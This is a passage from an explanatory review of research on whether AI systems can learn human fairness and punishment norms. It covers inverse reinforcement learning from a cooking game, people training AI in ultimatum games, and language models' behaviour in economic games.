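| Worth of accepting 2 dollars | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Share of 2-dollar offers refused | 73% | 27% |
| α that a learner without norms would infer | 0.5 | 0.17 |

The learner would conclude that people in the first town care three times as much about inequality. If it pooled the two towns, it would see half of the offers refused and infer an α of one third, which fits neither town. More data from the same offers would only make it more confident. More generally, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that when a model leaves out something that influences behaviour, such as people's beliefs or constraints, the learner wrongly attributes its effect to the reward function. Stanley and colleagues make the same point about motives, noting that concern for others will look like a dislike of inequality if a model has no term for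 altruism.

The mistake matters when someone moves. If a woman from the second town takes a job in the first and comes to share her new neighbours' expectations, she will refuse 73 per cent of 2-dollar offers. An assistant that had learned an α of 0.17 would predict that she would refuse only 27 per cent. It would accept offers on her behalf that she would refuse, or mistake the change in custom around her for a change in her values.

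Adding a norm to the model brings back the earlier problem in a new form. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that researchers try to repair faulty models of behaviour by adding detail by hand or by learning the model from data. But a responder who refuses 73 per cent of 2-dollar offers might expect 5 dollars and lose 1 for each dollar of shortfall, or expect 3 dollars and lose 3 for each dollar. Offers of 3 dollars would separate the two cases, since she would refuse 27 per cent of them in the first and 5 per cent in the second. This works only if the norm stays the same from one offer to the next, and people apply different norms to friends, employers and strangers. The AI would need separate evidence of what people in each setting consider right, such as the ratings that Krupka and Weber paid people to give, before it could tell from a refusal how much she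 cares about the norm.

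## Experiments in which an AI learns from people's choices

An AI might learn enough from people's choices to treat others roughly as people do, even if it can't determine all of their motives from those choices. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with a simple kind of generosity. They recorded people playing an online cooking game, used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from the recordings, and put an AI with that reward function into new situations.

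### A kitchen where one cook has further to walk

The game is a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks work in separate halves of a kitchen, and each tries to deliver as many onion soups as possible in 60 seconds. A soup takes three onions and earns 10 points. The cook on the left has onions close to her stove, while the cook on the right has to walk much further for his. She can leave an onion for him on a counter between the two halves, but this takes time away from making her own soup.

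The players were 190 White and 110 Latino adults living in the United States. Each played on the left, then on the right, then on the left again. Their partner was always a computer program, though they didn't know this. When the program played on the right, it called for help every time it walked past the counter empty-handed.

Oliveira and colleagues expected the Latino players to help more, because earlier research had described Latino Americans as more collectivist than White Americans. In the first round, Latino players gave away an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players gave away 0.14. But players within each group differed much more than the group averages did. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so the averages were only about 0.4 of a standard deviation apart.

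In the second round, half the players had a partner who left onions for them, and the other half had a partner who never shared. Players who had received help shared about twice as much in the third round as in the first, while the others hardly changed. The difference between Latino and White players was statistically significant only in the first round. If a minute of help from a stranger can double how much people share, the first-round averages are not fixed for either group, and an AI trained on the third round would have learned something different.

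The AI learned only from the first round. The researchers cut the recordings into 2,958 short stretches, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when she put it in her own pot or on the shared counter. Only 476 ended on the counter. Eighteen numbers described each moment, including the player's position relative to the stove, the direction she was facing and whether the other cook had an onion. A small neural network turned these numbers into a reward.

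The network starts with arbitrary rewards. The computer trains an artificial cook to earn as much of that reward as it can, then compares the situations the cook gets into with those the human players got into. It raises the reward for situations the players were in more often than the cook, lowers it for those they were in less often, and trains the cook again. After many repetitions, the artificial cook should behave much like the players.

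Oliveira and colleagues trained one AI on the Latino players and another on the White players. On a scale where a cook values having onions in her own pot at 1, the AI trained on Latino players valued the other cook's having an onion at 0.27, and the AI trained on White players valued it at 0.08. The first value is more than three times the second, but Latino players gave away only 1.7 times as many onions per soup, so it would be wrong to conclude that they cared three times as much.

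It is also unclear what the players cared about. A player who shared an onion may have wanted both cooks to have the same chance, felt sorry for a partner who kept calling for help, or hoped that someone would help her later. Any of these motives would raise the reward that the AI learned to assign when the other cook had an onion. Oliveira and colleagues recorded what players did but didn't ask what they believed or intended, so the recordings don't show which motive a player had.

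### From onions to money

An AI with a reward function can still work out what to do if someone moves the stove, which an AI that had copied the players' movements could not do. Oliveira and colleagues tested this in six new kitchens. Giving an onion away took fewer steps than cooking with it in three of them, more steps in two, and about the same number in one. The researchers divided the average reward per step on the way to the shared counter by the average reward per step on the way to the cook's own pot. The AI trained on Latino players had the higher ratio in every kitchen.

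They then moved the AI to a game about money, in which it starts with 5 units and another agent starts with 2. At each of 100 steps, both agents lose 1 or 2 units to expenses, and the AI can either keep what it has or donate 1 unit. Both occasionally receive a salary. On average the AI earns 10 units every eight steps and spends 9.6, so it can rarely spare much. The other agent earns 2 units in that time and has the same expenses.

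The researchers translated the rewards by hand. The reward for having onions in one's own pot became a reward of 1 for having any money. The reward for the other cook having an onion became a reward of 0.27 or 0.08 for the other agent having any money. They also added a penalty of 1 whenever the AI ran out of money.

These numbers give a rough estimate of when each AI should donate, assuming that one unit keeps whoever holds it from running out for one step. An AI that runs out misses a reward of 1 and receives a penalty of 1, so it is 2 worse off. The AI trained on Latino players gains 0.27 if the other agent has money, so it should donate when its chance of needing the unit itself is below 0.27/2, or 13.5 per cent. For the AI trained on White players, the limit is 4 per cent. The AI trained on Latino players did donate more often, and both AIs tended to donate when they had plenty and the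 other agent had run out.

This result follows almost directly from the numbers the researchers put in, since an AI that gets more reward when another agent has money will usually give more away. It would be more informative to know whether Latino people also donate more than White people in the money game, but the researchers didn't have people play it. Oliveira and colleagues say that this would test whether the AI had learned the groups' values or only how they play one cooking game. They mention an experiment in which Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently once the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. Similarly, the Orma gave differently in a game that reminded them of a harambee.

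The AI also didn't learn to care about equal shares. Its reward depends only on whether the other agent has any money, so it gets the same reward if it has 99 units and the other agent has 1 as if both have 50. This is closer to not wanting anyone to be destitute than to the dislike of having more than others in Fehr and Schmidt's model. The AI couldn't have learned about punishment either, because a cook on the right who got no help had no way to punish the other cook.

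The original difference between the groups may also not have been cultural. Women made up 78 per cent of the White players but only 52 per cent of the Latino players, and Oliveira and colleagues name gender and political leaning as possible influences on sharing. All players received a fixed payment, about 2 dollars on the main recruitment site, regardless of how many soups they delivered, so sharing an onion lowered their score but not their pay. The experiment shows that inverse reinforcement learning can pick up a modest difference in how two groups of people play a game, but it is still unclear whether the method can learn a group's values.

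### People who know that an AI is learning from them

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people choose as they would if no AI were learning from them. The players in the cooking game had no reason to choose differently, but many users of an AI assistant will know that it learns from what they do. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether knowing this changes how people respond in the ultimatum game.

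Each participant in their first experiment responded to 24 offers of 1 to 6 dollars out of 10. Half of the offers came from a proposer labelled as a person and half from one labelled as an AI. The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI and that they would face this AI in a second session a few weeks later. These participants saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round. The other 103 heard nothing about training. Those who believed they were training an AI refused more offers of 1 to 3 dollars than the other group did. The researchers classed these offers as unfair. Both groups refused about the same number of offers of 4 to 6 dollars.

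They might have done this for their own benefit, since an AI that had learned to make better offers would pay them more in the second session. In a further experiment, the researchers therefore told some participants that the AI they trained would face only other people. The table gives the increase in refusals of unfair offers relative to people who weren't training an AI. The increases are in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

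| Participants | Number | Increase in refusals of unfair offers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, training an AI they would meet | 110 | 0.36 |
| Second experiment, training an AI they would meet | 127 | 0.62 |
| Second experiment, training an AI only others would meet | 107 | 0.69 |

People who trained an AI for strangers refused at least as often as people who trained one for themselves, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Both groups in the second experiment also accepted slightly fewer of the better offers, mainly those of $4.

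Refusing cost them very little. At the end, the computer picked one of the 24 rounds and paid participants 5 per cent of what they had earned in it. A 2-dollar offer was worth 10 cents if the computer picked that round, and less than half a cent on average. The experiment shows that people will give up some money to train an AI, but they might not give up much, given that the villagers in north-east India accepted a low share of 20,000 rupees.

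*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments of this kind, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants. People again refused more unfair offers when they thought they were training an AI, whether or not they could benefit from it. The researchers then invited participants back and told them that no AI would learn from their responses. Those who had trained an AI before still refused more often. Treiman and colleagues conclude that refusing had become a habit.

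In the experiments above, the AI was going to make offers. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) had people train an AI that would respond to offers instead. The participants, or other people, would make offers to it in a later session. This change means that a selfish person should accept low offers rather than reject them. Suppose a participant accepts 2 dollars out of 10 and the AI learns to accept such offers. She earns 2 dollars now and can keep 8 when she makes the AI a low offer later. If she refuses and the AI learns to insist on half, she earns nothing now and 5 dollars later. Across three experiments, people training the AI nevertheless rejected unfair offers.

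### Do people want a fair AI?

Treiman and colleagues wrote in 2023 that people are intrinsically motivated to make AI fair. Participants who trained an AI for strangers look like altruistic punishers, since they gave up money so that a proposer would treat other people better. They could not expect to earn more from that AI, and the strangers could not thank them.

But Treiman and colleagues point out that participants who expected to return for a second session may have trained an AI for strangers in the hope that strangers were doing the same for them. The researchers suggest removing the second session to see whether people still refuse more offers.

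Another problem is that only the people training an AI saw the picture of the webcam. It may have made them feel watched, and onlookers in the Pennsylvania experiment punished more when they felt watched. Ultimatum responders seem to care less about an audience, so the picture probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Researchers could easily check by showing the picture to everyone or to no one.

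Wouter Kool, one of the three researchers, said in Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that people "may not really be thinking about the future consequences." The training may just have brought out a tendency to reject offers that seem unfair. The 2025 results fit this suggestion, since people who had thought about the consequences for themselves would have accepted low offers. Treiman and colleagues therefore interpret those refusals as intuitive.

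However, someone who values fairness for its own sake might refuse even after thinking ahead, because she wants the AI to reject unfair offers, including her own, and accepts earning less as a result. To check for this, researchers could ask participants beforehand what the AI would learn from a refusal and how much money that would cost them later. If those who answered correctly refused as often as the rest, it would be hard to attribute their refusals to a failure to think ahead.

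People kept refusing after the training ended, when refusing could no longer improve any AI. Their refusals therefore pass Sotala's test for an intrinsic value, at least for as long as the researchers watched. But a habit would pass it too, and Treiman and colleagues think they found a habit.

### What the AI would learn

Whatever the motive, an AI that treated these refusals as ordinary choices would misjudge the person who made them. Suppose a responder has an α of one third and a choice precision k of 1, so that she normally refuses half of all 2-dollar offers, but she refuses 73 per cent of them while training an AI. The AI would infer an α of 0.5 and predict that she will refuse 27 per cent of 3-dollar offers in ordinary life, when she will actually refuse 16 per cent.

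An AI could avoid this mistake by allowing for the effect of training. If it assumed that teaching was worth 1 dollar to her each time she refused, it could explain the 73 per cent without raising α. But to learn how much teaching was worth to her, it would have to observe her choices when she believes no AI is learning. It would have to do this before the training began, because people who had trained an AI kept refusing afterwards.

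Treiman and colleagues describe the extra refusals as a bias in the training data, but they could also be useful information. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that a person who wants a robot to learn her goals often does better by choosing actions that teach it than by doing what would be best if she were alone. A driving instructor, for example, brakes earlier than he normally would so that the learner notices. A responder who refuses more offers while she trains an AI may likewise be showing it how she wants an AI to behave. An assistant that mistook this for how she wants her own offers handled would turn down money that she would have taken.

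What an AI proposer learns from refusals also depends on its goal, which participants in the 2023 experiments didn't know. An AI that aims to keep as much money as possible will start to offer half once it expects people to refuse low offers often enough. Someone watching it play the ultimatum game might then think it had learned to be fair, but as a dictator it would keep all 10 dollars. Participants who gave up money to teach it fairness would have taught it to be fair only as a means of keeping more money.

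### Learning from ratings

People can also teach an AI by rating actions. This avoids some of these problems because people can say directly what they think is fair. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied how well an AI can apply such ratings to actions for which it has been given none. They wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including fairness and honesty, and the researchers averaged the ratings of 20 people.

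An artificial agent then learned one scale at a time. At each of 1,000 steps it chose one of several actions and received a reward close to that action's average rating. While learning, it could choose from only 25 of the actions. Afterwards it had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

To predict the rating of a new action, the agent relies on how similar the action is to those it already knows. In the simplest case, it knows two actions and the new one is equally similar to both. If we count ratings from the midpoint of 50, its prediction is

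c × (first rating + second rating) / (1 + d),

where c is the similarity of the new action to each of the known ones and d is the similarity between the known ones. Suppose people have given fairness ratings of 20 to taking the larger share of a joint prize and 30 to taking credit for a colleague's work. Counted from the midpoint, these are −30 and −20. The new action is pocketing tips that belong to the whole staff. With c at 0.6 and d at 0.5, the prediction is 0.6 × (−50) / 1.5 = −20, which is a rating of 30. An agent that saw little connection between tips and prizes, with c at 0.1, would predict a rating of about 47 and consider the action nearly neutral.

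The researchers took these similarities from language models and compared them with people's judgements of which actions were alike. Agents whose similarities were closer to the human ones chose better-rated actions, both during learning and with new actions, and chose fewer actions rated below 50. This held for most of the ten scales, except that human-like similarities gave no reliable advantage with new actions on the scale for how difficult an action is. They also didn't help in a control test where the reward was the number of characters in the action's description.

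The Gnau show how an agent could share people's dislike of unfairness and still get a case wrong. To a Gnau villager, a very large gift is similar to a debt, while to most Americans it is similar to a favour. An agent that judged similarity as most Americans do could learn every Gnau rating of debts and still misjudge large gifts. All the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, as Wynn and colleagues acknowledge, so their experiment couldn't reveal this kind of mistake. Averaging 20 people's ratings also hides disagreement among them.

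The agent learned which actions people call fair and could judge new ones. But the raters didn't have to give up anything when they rated actions, so the agent had no evidence of what any of them would give up for fairness.

### Building fairness in, and learning to punish

Before researchers tried to learn such preferences from people, some wrote them into artificial agents by hand. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind added the two terms of Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the rewards of agents that learn by trial and error. Because these agents collect rewards over time, they compare running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less.

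In one game, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. Selfish agents all stayed and picked apples until none were left. Agents that disliked being ahead learned to go and clean. In another game, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many, and agents can fine one another. Agents that disliked being behind fined those that took too many, which protected the supply.

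The researchers didn't reward these agents for punishing. The agents fined others because it reduced a gap that their reward function penalized, but an observer who saw only the fines could easily conclude that they valued punishment itself. Because the researchers chose the two numbers in the reward function, α and β, we can check an inferred motive against the real one, which we can't do with people. The agents would therefore be good subjects for testing inverse reinforcement learning, since a method that can't recover a motive this simple is unlikely to do better with a person.

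*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), by Raphael Koster and colleagues, also at DeepMind, describes a system that learned from people's votes and came closer to learning about punishment from human data. People played a kind of public goods game in which the AI divided the common pot, and they voted on whether they preferred its scheme or one designed by humans. The AI learned to win votes. Its scheme compensated players who had started with less money and gave free riders a poor return, and it won a majority of the votes.

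The AI had learned that people will vote for a scheme that penalises free riders. But the money withheld from free riders went to everyone else, so contributors had a selfish reason to vote for the scheme, and voting cost them nothing. We therefore can't tell from the votes whether people would pay to make a free rider poorer if they got none of his money.

None of these systems inferred a preference for punishing from human choices. The cooking game offered no way to punish, and the ratings involved no decision about punishment. The ultimatum responders in the training experiments did punish proposers, but the researchers were studying the responders and did not infer a reward function from their refusals. The closest is the model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to people learning a Teacher's α and β from feedback, but the learners were human and the model had no separate term for wanting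 to punish.

Data for a real test would be easy to collect with existing games. People would play versions in which punishment is open or secret, costly or free, and in which they can sometimes compensate the victim instead. An AI would learn from some versions and predict what the same people do in the others. If it had mistaken people's wish to deter for a wish for retribution, it would predict too much punishment in the secret versions. If it had mistaken their wish to help the victim for a wish to hurt the culprit, it would predict too much punishment when they could compensate the victim. The cooking experiment had no such check, because nobody compared the AI's behaviour in the new games with people's.

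## Language models trained on human text: do they share and punish as people do?

A language model can play the ultimatum game without special training. A researcher describes the rules in a prompt, asks the model to make an offer or respond to one, and repeats the request to see how much the answers vary. In 2023 Gati Aher and colleagues found that a model's offers and refusals resembled people's, according to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025). The model almost always accepted half of the money or more and almost never accepted less than a tenth. A year later Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues tried a wider set of games and found that chatbots tended to be more generous and cooperative than most people.

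Newer experiments with more models and less familiar games make it hard to believe that models in general pick up human fairness simply by learning to predict human writing, though these earlier results could suggest it.

### Six models and the ultimatum game

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models with sums of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 dollars. The model played for itself in some prompts and advised a user in others. The other player was either a person or another AI. They repeated each combination at least 50 times, starting afresh each time. To study refusals, they asked for the lowest share the model would accept. The last column of the table gives the α that Fehr and Schmidt's formula implies for a responder with that threshold.

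| Model | Average offer | Lowest share accepted, on average | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |

People offer slightly more than 40 per cent on average. The larger Llama model's average is close to that, but it gave away about 92 per cent when it played for itself against another AI, and advised users in the same position to offer about 20 per cent.

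Four of the models offered smaller shares as the pot grew, by 5 to 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase, while GPT-5 mini hardly changed and Gemma's average offer rose. By the paper's fitted estimates, DeepSeek offered another AI 54 per cent of 10 dollars but only 6 per cent of 10,000, yet it advised users facing another person to offer nearly half at every amount. Gemma advised users facing an AI to offer almost nothing out of 10 dollars and about 86 per cent of 10,000.

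With 10 dollars at stake, the smallest offer that Mistral and the smaller Llama model would accept averaged more than 4 dollars, and for DeepSeek and Gemma it averaged slightly more than 2. On average, these four would reject 2 dollars, as most of Calvillo and Burgeno's students did, while GPT-5 mini and the larger Llama model would accept it. The smaller Llama model rejected anything below half, unless it was playing for itself against another AI, when it accepted much less. The larger one accepted about 2 per cent of 10 dollars from another AI but rejected less than about half of 10,000 dollars. Villagers in north-east India, by contrast, refused less often when more money was at stake.

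Inequity aversion can't explain offers of more than half, because they cost the proposer money and leave him with the smaller share. The models' explanations for these offers mostly concern the risk of refusal, and mention fairness mainly as a way to get the offer accepted. In one case Mistral advised a user to keep 1 dollar and give 9 to an AI responder. Its explanation was instrumental, but the advice was a poor way to earn money. Even if half of all responders refused even splits, the user would earn 2.50 dollars on average by offering half, and at most 1 dollar by following the advice.

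Araujo and Uhlig suspect that the models' generosity comes from training on human feedback, which may reward politeness too much. They did not test any model before and after such training, so this is a conjecture. GPT-5 mini is evidence against a simple version of it, because that model was also trained to follow instructions but offered less than any other. If feedback training is responsible, its effect must depend on what each company's raters and training goals favoured.

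They also warn that generous models would make poor agents for a firm that wants to maximise profit. Users may not want an assistant that only seeks profit, though. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people found refusing an offer on someone's behalf no less appropriate when a language model did it than when a person did. But they objected more to a low offer in the dictator game when a language model made it.

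### Models as onlookers

Third-party punishment should be a harder test of fairness than the ultimatum game, because the model has to give something up for a stranger. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) ran the same game with 1,017 Chinese adults and with four models. They gave each model 1,017 descriptions, each matching one participant's age, gender and psychological test scores. One player divided 30 points with another, keeping between 15 and 20. An onlooker with 10 points could then reduce the divider's earnings to nothing by giving up a set number of points, which varied from 0 to 9.

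The human onlookers punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishing became more expensive. The models punished more often than people did, and their punishment rose much more abruptly with inequality. They rarely punished an even split, but their punishment jumped as soon as the divider kept 16 points instead of 15, and it stayed high for more unequal splits. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, responded more to the price than the other two did, though still less than people. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four, punished more when punishing was more expensive. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) also found high rates of punishment in a similar game with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.

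This looks more like applying a rule than disliking inequality. After a 16–14 division, punishment leaves one player with nothing and the other with 14, which widens the gap from 2 points to 14.

It's also unclear what "costly" means for a language model. The human onlookers kept the money they earned, though 9 points were worth little over one US cent. A model can't spend points, and nothing in the experiment made it worse off for losing them. It can only imitate a person with something to lose, and most of these models did so poorly. When a model gives up points, that is therefore much weaker evidence of a value than when a person does.

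Liu and colleagues also asked the models to rate their feelings after seeing each division. The models reported stronger negative feelings about unfair divisions than people did, and most punished more when they had to report their feelings than when they didn't. The researchers conclude that something like emotion guides the models' decisions. A simpler explanation is that after writing down a very negative feeling, a model produces what usually follows anger in human writing. Whatever the cause, the effect resembles one in people, who also punished more after reporting their feelings than after solving a math problem.

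### Punishing others for what the model does itself

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, by Li and Shirado (2025), models from four companies played six games, 100 times each. The table shows how generous six of the models were and how often they paid to punish someone else for not cooperating.

| Model | Average gift as dictator | Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | Punished as victim | Punished as onlooker |
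|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 79% | 100% |

Li and Shirado emphasise that the reasoning models cooperated less than their non-reasoning counterparts. When they had GPT-4o work through its decision in a public goods game in 15 steps, its cooperation also fell, from 96 per cent to 33 per cent. If a model cooperated because it valued fairness, thinking longer shouldn't eliminate most of its cooperation, unless the extra steps directed its attention to its own payoff. They may have, since the final step in one example was to "ensure self-interest".

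In the table, DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated with its own partner but always paid to punish somebody who had failed to cooperate with a third player. By contrast, among the adults whom Yamagishi and colleagues tested, those who punished on a stranger's behalf were more generous than average. GPT-4o punished 13 per cent of the time as a victim and 98 per cent as an onlooker, whereas human victims usually punish more than onlookers do. Human punishment probably starts with anger at being cheated, and GPT-4o shows little sign of that in this game. A model that has learned from text that a good person stands up for others and doesn't hold grudges might behave this way.

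### Groups that can punish and reward

Models, like people, behave differently depending on the options a game gives them. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy could join either a group whose members could reward or punish one another or a group whose members couldn't. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the recipient.

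People in the original experiment gave out about 1.7 punishments for every reward. Every model preferred rewards. GPT-4o almost never punished here, though it nearly always did when Li and Shirado made it an onlooker. Its punishments in their game may therefore be weak evidence that it wants to make offenders worse off, since punishing may have been the only way it could show disapproval.

Copies of Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 of their 20 tokens, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed, while copies of the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. In one published explanation, Llama wrote that contributing everything would maximise its own payoff. With seven players in a group, each token contributed returned only 23 per cent of a token to the contributor, so this was wrong unless the other players rewarded Llama generously. Llama's high contributions therefore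 may not reflect fairness, since a selfish player who made the same mistake would contribute just as much.

Punishment raises contributions in most human groups, but it often fails to do so among language models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Of the nine that could be compared with and without punishment, four contributed less in the last round when players could punish. Contributions fell furthest among the models that spent the most on punishment.

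*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) likewise found no gain from punishment in models of any size it tested. The models punished higher contributors more. This resembles the antisocial punishment in Muscat and Athens, but revenge doesn't seem to explain it, because the punishment a model received was almost uncorrelated with the punishment it gave in the next round.

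Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes reported in 2024 that societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, which passed on strategies from one generation to the next, earned more when the agents could punish. The option to punish did not raise earnings in societies of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash agents.

### Cooperating in the last round

The last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is a rough test of whether a model values cooperation for its own sake, because the other player has no later round in which to punish defection. People usually cooperate in only 10 to 20 per cent of last rounds.

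Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompts gave the number of rounds in the game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first of ten rounds and more than half of the time until the ninth, but never in the tenth, so its cooperation was apparently instrumental. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and did so 57 per cent of the time in the last. Affonso suggests that cooperation is a terminal (roughly, intrinsic) value for the Claude models, though he acknowledges that they may just not reason backwards from the end of the game.

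Claude's record fits that second possibility well. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after it had defected. If Opus 4.6 followed the same pattern in the last round, it would cooperate 57 per cent of the time if about 59 per cent of its opponents had just cooperated. These opponents were computer programs with fixed strategies, some of which always defected. So a model that copied its opponent's last move, regardless of how many rounds were left, could produce roughly the same result. Copying the opponent's last move is also the most famous strategy in the literature on this game, so the model's training text will have included many descriptions of it.

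Claude's result is still closer than Gemini's to what we would expect from an intrinsic value. But Affonso ran each combination of game and opponent only once for the most capable models, so the estimates for individual models are imprecise.

He also found that cooperation varied widely between companies and between generations of models. It fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 nano, but rose from 8 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. These companies probably train their models on much of the same human writing. If so, the text alone doesn't determine how a model treats others, and the later stages of training must matter a great deal.

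### A learned value or a remembered experiment

A model could refuse a 2-dollar offer only because it has read that people do. Araujo and Uhlig think such copying plays little or no role in their results, because the models' explanations don't suggest it. But a model can reproduce a familiar result without mentioning its source, and Araujo and Uhlig also warn that these explanations don't reliably show how a model arrived at an offer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models, like people, refuse more unfair offers after a prompt meant to induce sadness or disgust, but it notes that the models may have learned about this effect from descriptions of the experiments with people.

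Bin Tareaf tested for copying by changing the game so that the familiar answer was wrong. The players divided 100 points, and a responder who refused an offer received 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who wanted either to gain points or to punish low offers should then refuse every offer below 40. In published experiments, people typically start to refuse at about a third of the money. Bin Tareaf showed each model a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points, so that the result would not depend on what other copies of the model offered.

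Only one of the twelve models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, put its threshold in the right place. It was the only reasoning model among them, and it refused offers of 10 to 37 points more than 95 per cent of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Two models moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, three kept them where they were and three never had a clear threshold. Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the ordinary game but acquired one in the altered game, where it refused offers up to 30 points and accepted 33 and 37. Accepting those two offers gave up 7 and 3 points for no apparent reason. Bin Tareaf concludes that Qwen3-32B was following a remembered human threshold.

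Most of these models therefore weren't responding to what a refusal would achieve. The test can't show that the successful model valued fairness, because a purely selfish responder would make the same choices. To test for fairness, researchers could use the variations that separate people's motives, such as the impunity game and splits chosen at random by a computer. They would need to disguise these games, for example as two villages dividing water from a well, so that a model couldn't recognise a published experiment. A model that valued fair treatment should refuse less often when the split is random, whatever is being divided.

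A value should also be stable when only the wording changes. Bin Tareaf found that listing the same two actions in the opposite order reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points in one model and by 40 in another. Asking a third model to reason step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 points. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found that models often prefer fair splits in the dictator game, but that this changes considerably with the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). People are sensitive to framing too, as List's dictators were when he let them take money, although that changed what they could do, whereas reordering the actions doesn't change the game.

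Researchers can find out which stage of training produces a preference by comparing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the version its developer has trained further. If the base model already refused low offers, that preference would come from the text. *Coopshift* (2026) uses this design to study cooperation, comparing released stages of the same models under the same rules. *Whose Norms?* (2026) uses it to study conflicts between a cultural norm and an individual's preference. Further training made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more likely to allow the individual's preference, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral follow the norm more.

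### Predicting people without sharing their values

A model can predict how people respond to unfairness without responding that way itself. *BehaviorBench* (2026) gave models a person's choices in some games and asked them to predict what the same person did in another. Claude Opus 5 had an average error of 12.3 for proposers' offers and 15.6 for responders' decisions, about half those of the small model Qwen3-4B. But its error for contributions to a public good was 33.4, higher than Qwen3-4B's 24.7. Greater general ability seems to help models predict some social choices but not others.

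Developers can also train a model specifically to predict people's choices. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of people's choices in psychological experiments, to make what they call a foundation model of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts human behaviour remarkably well in tests but questions what this shows about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity.

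The same objection applies to values. A model can predict when a responder will next refuse an offer without having learned why she refuses. We could say it had learned her reasons only if it also predicted her choices in new kinds of games. Even then, it would have learned a fact about her without necessarily coming to hold her values.

### Whose fairness a model learns

Models learn from people who write a lot, mostly in a few languages. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues gave a GPT model an international survey of values and compared its answers with those of people in many countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's. That model is old now, and a survey measures what people say, whereas many of the differences Henrich and colleagues found were in what people did with money.

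There is less evidence about fairness games. Affonso cites work showing that cooperation in language models depends on the language and cultural setting of the prompt. This doesn't show whether a model prompted in Swahili behaves like Swahili speakers or just differently from the same model prompted in English. The Gnau and the Au would be a demanding test. A model that had learned their norms should predict that a responder will turn down an offer of 70 per cent of the money because a large gift creates a debt, and should not predict the same for a student in Boston.

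Models also miss much of the variety within a society. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* notes that people's choices in these games usually cluster around several values, which suggests different types of people, while a model's choices usually cluster around one. A model would replace Yamagishi's generous punishers and selfish refusers with a single moderately fair responder who resembles neither group.

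Researchers can restore some of the variety by describing a particular person in the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that their models behaved more like people when given such descriptions. But the descriptions included each participant's score on a test of how strongly they react to injustice, which an assistant would not normally have. An assistant given only the user's age, gender and country would have to infer the rest from what people have written about such users, and could easily substitute a stereotype for the user's own sense of fairness.

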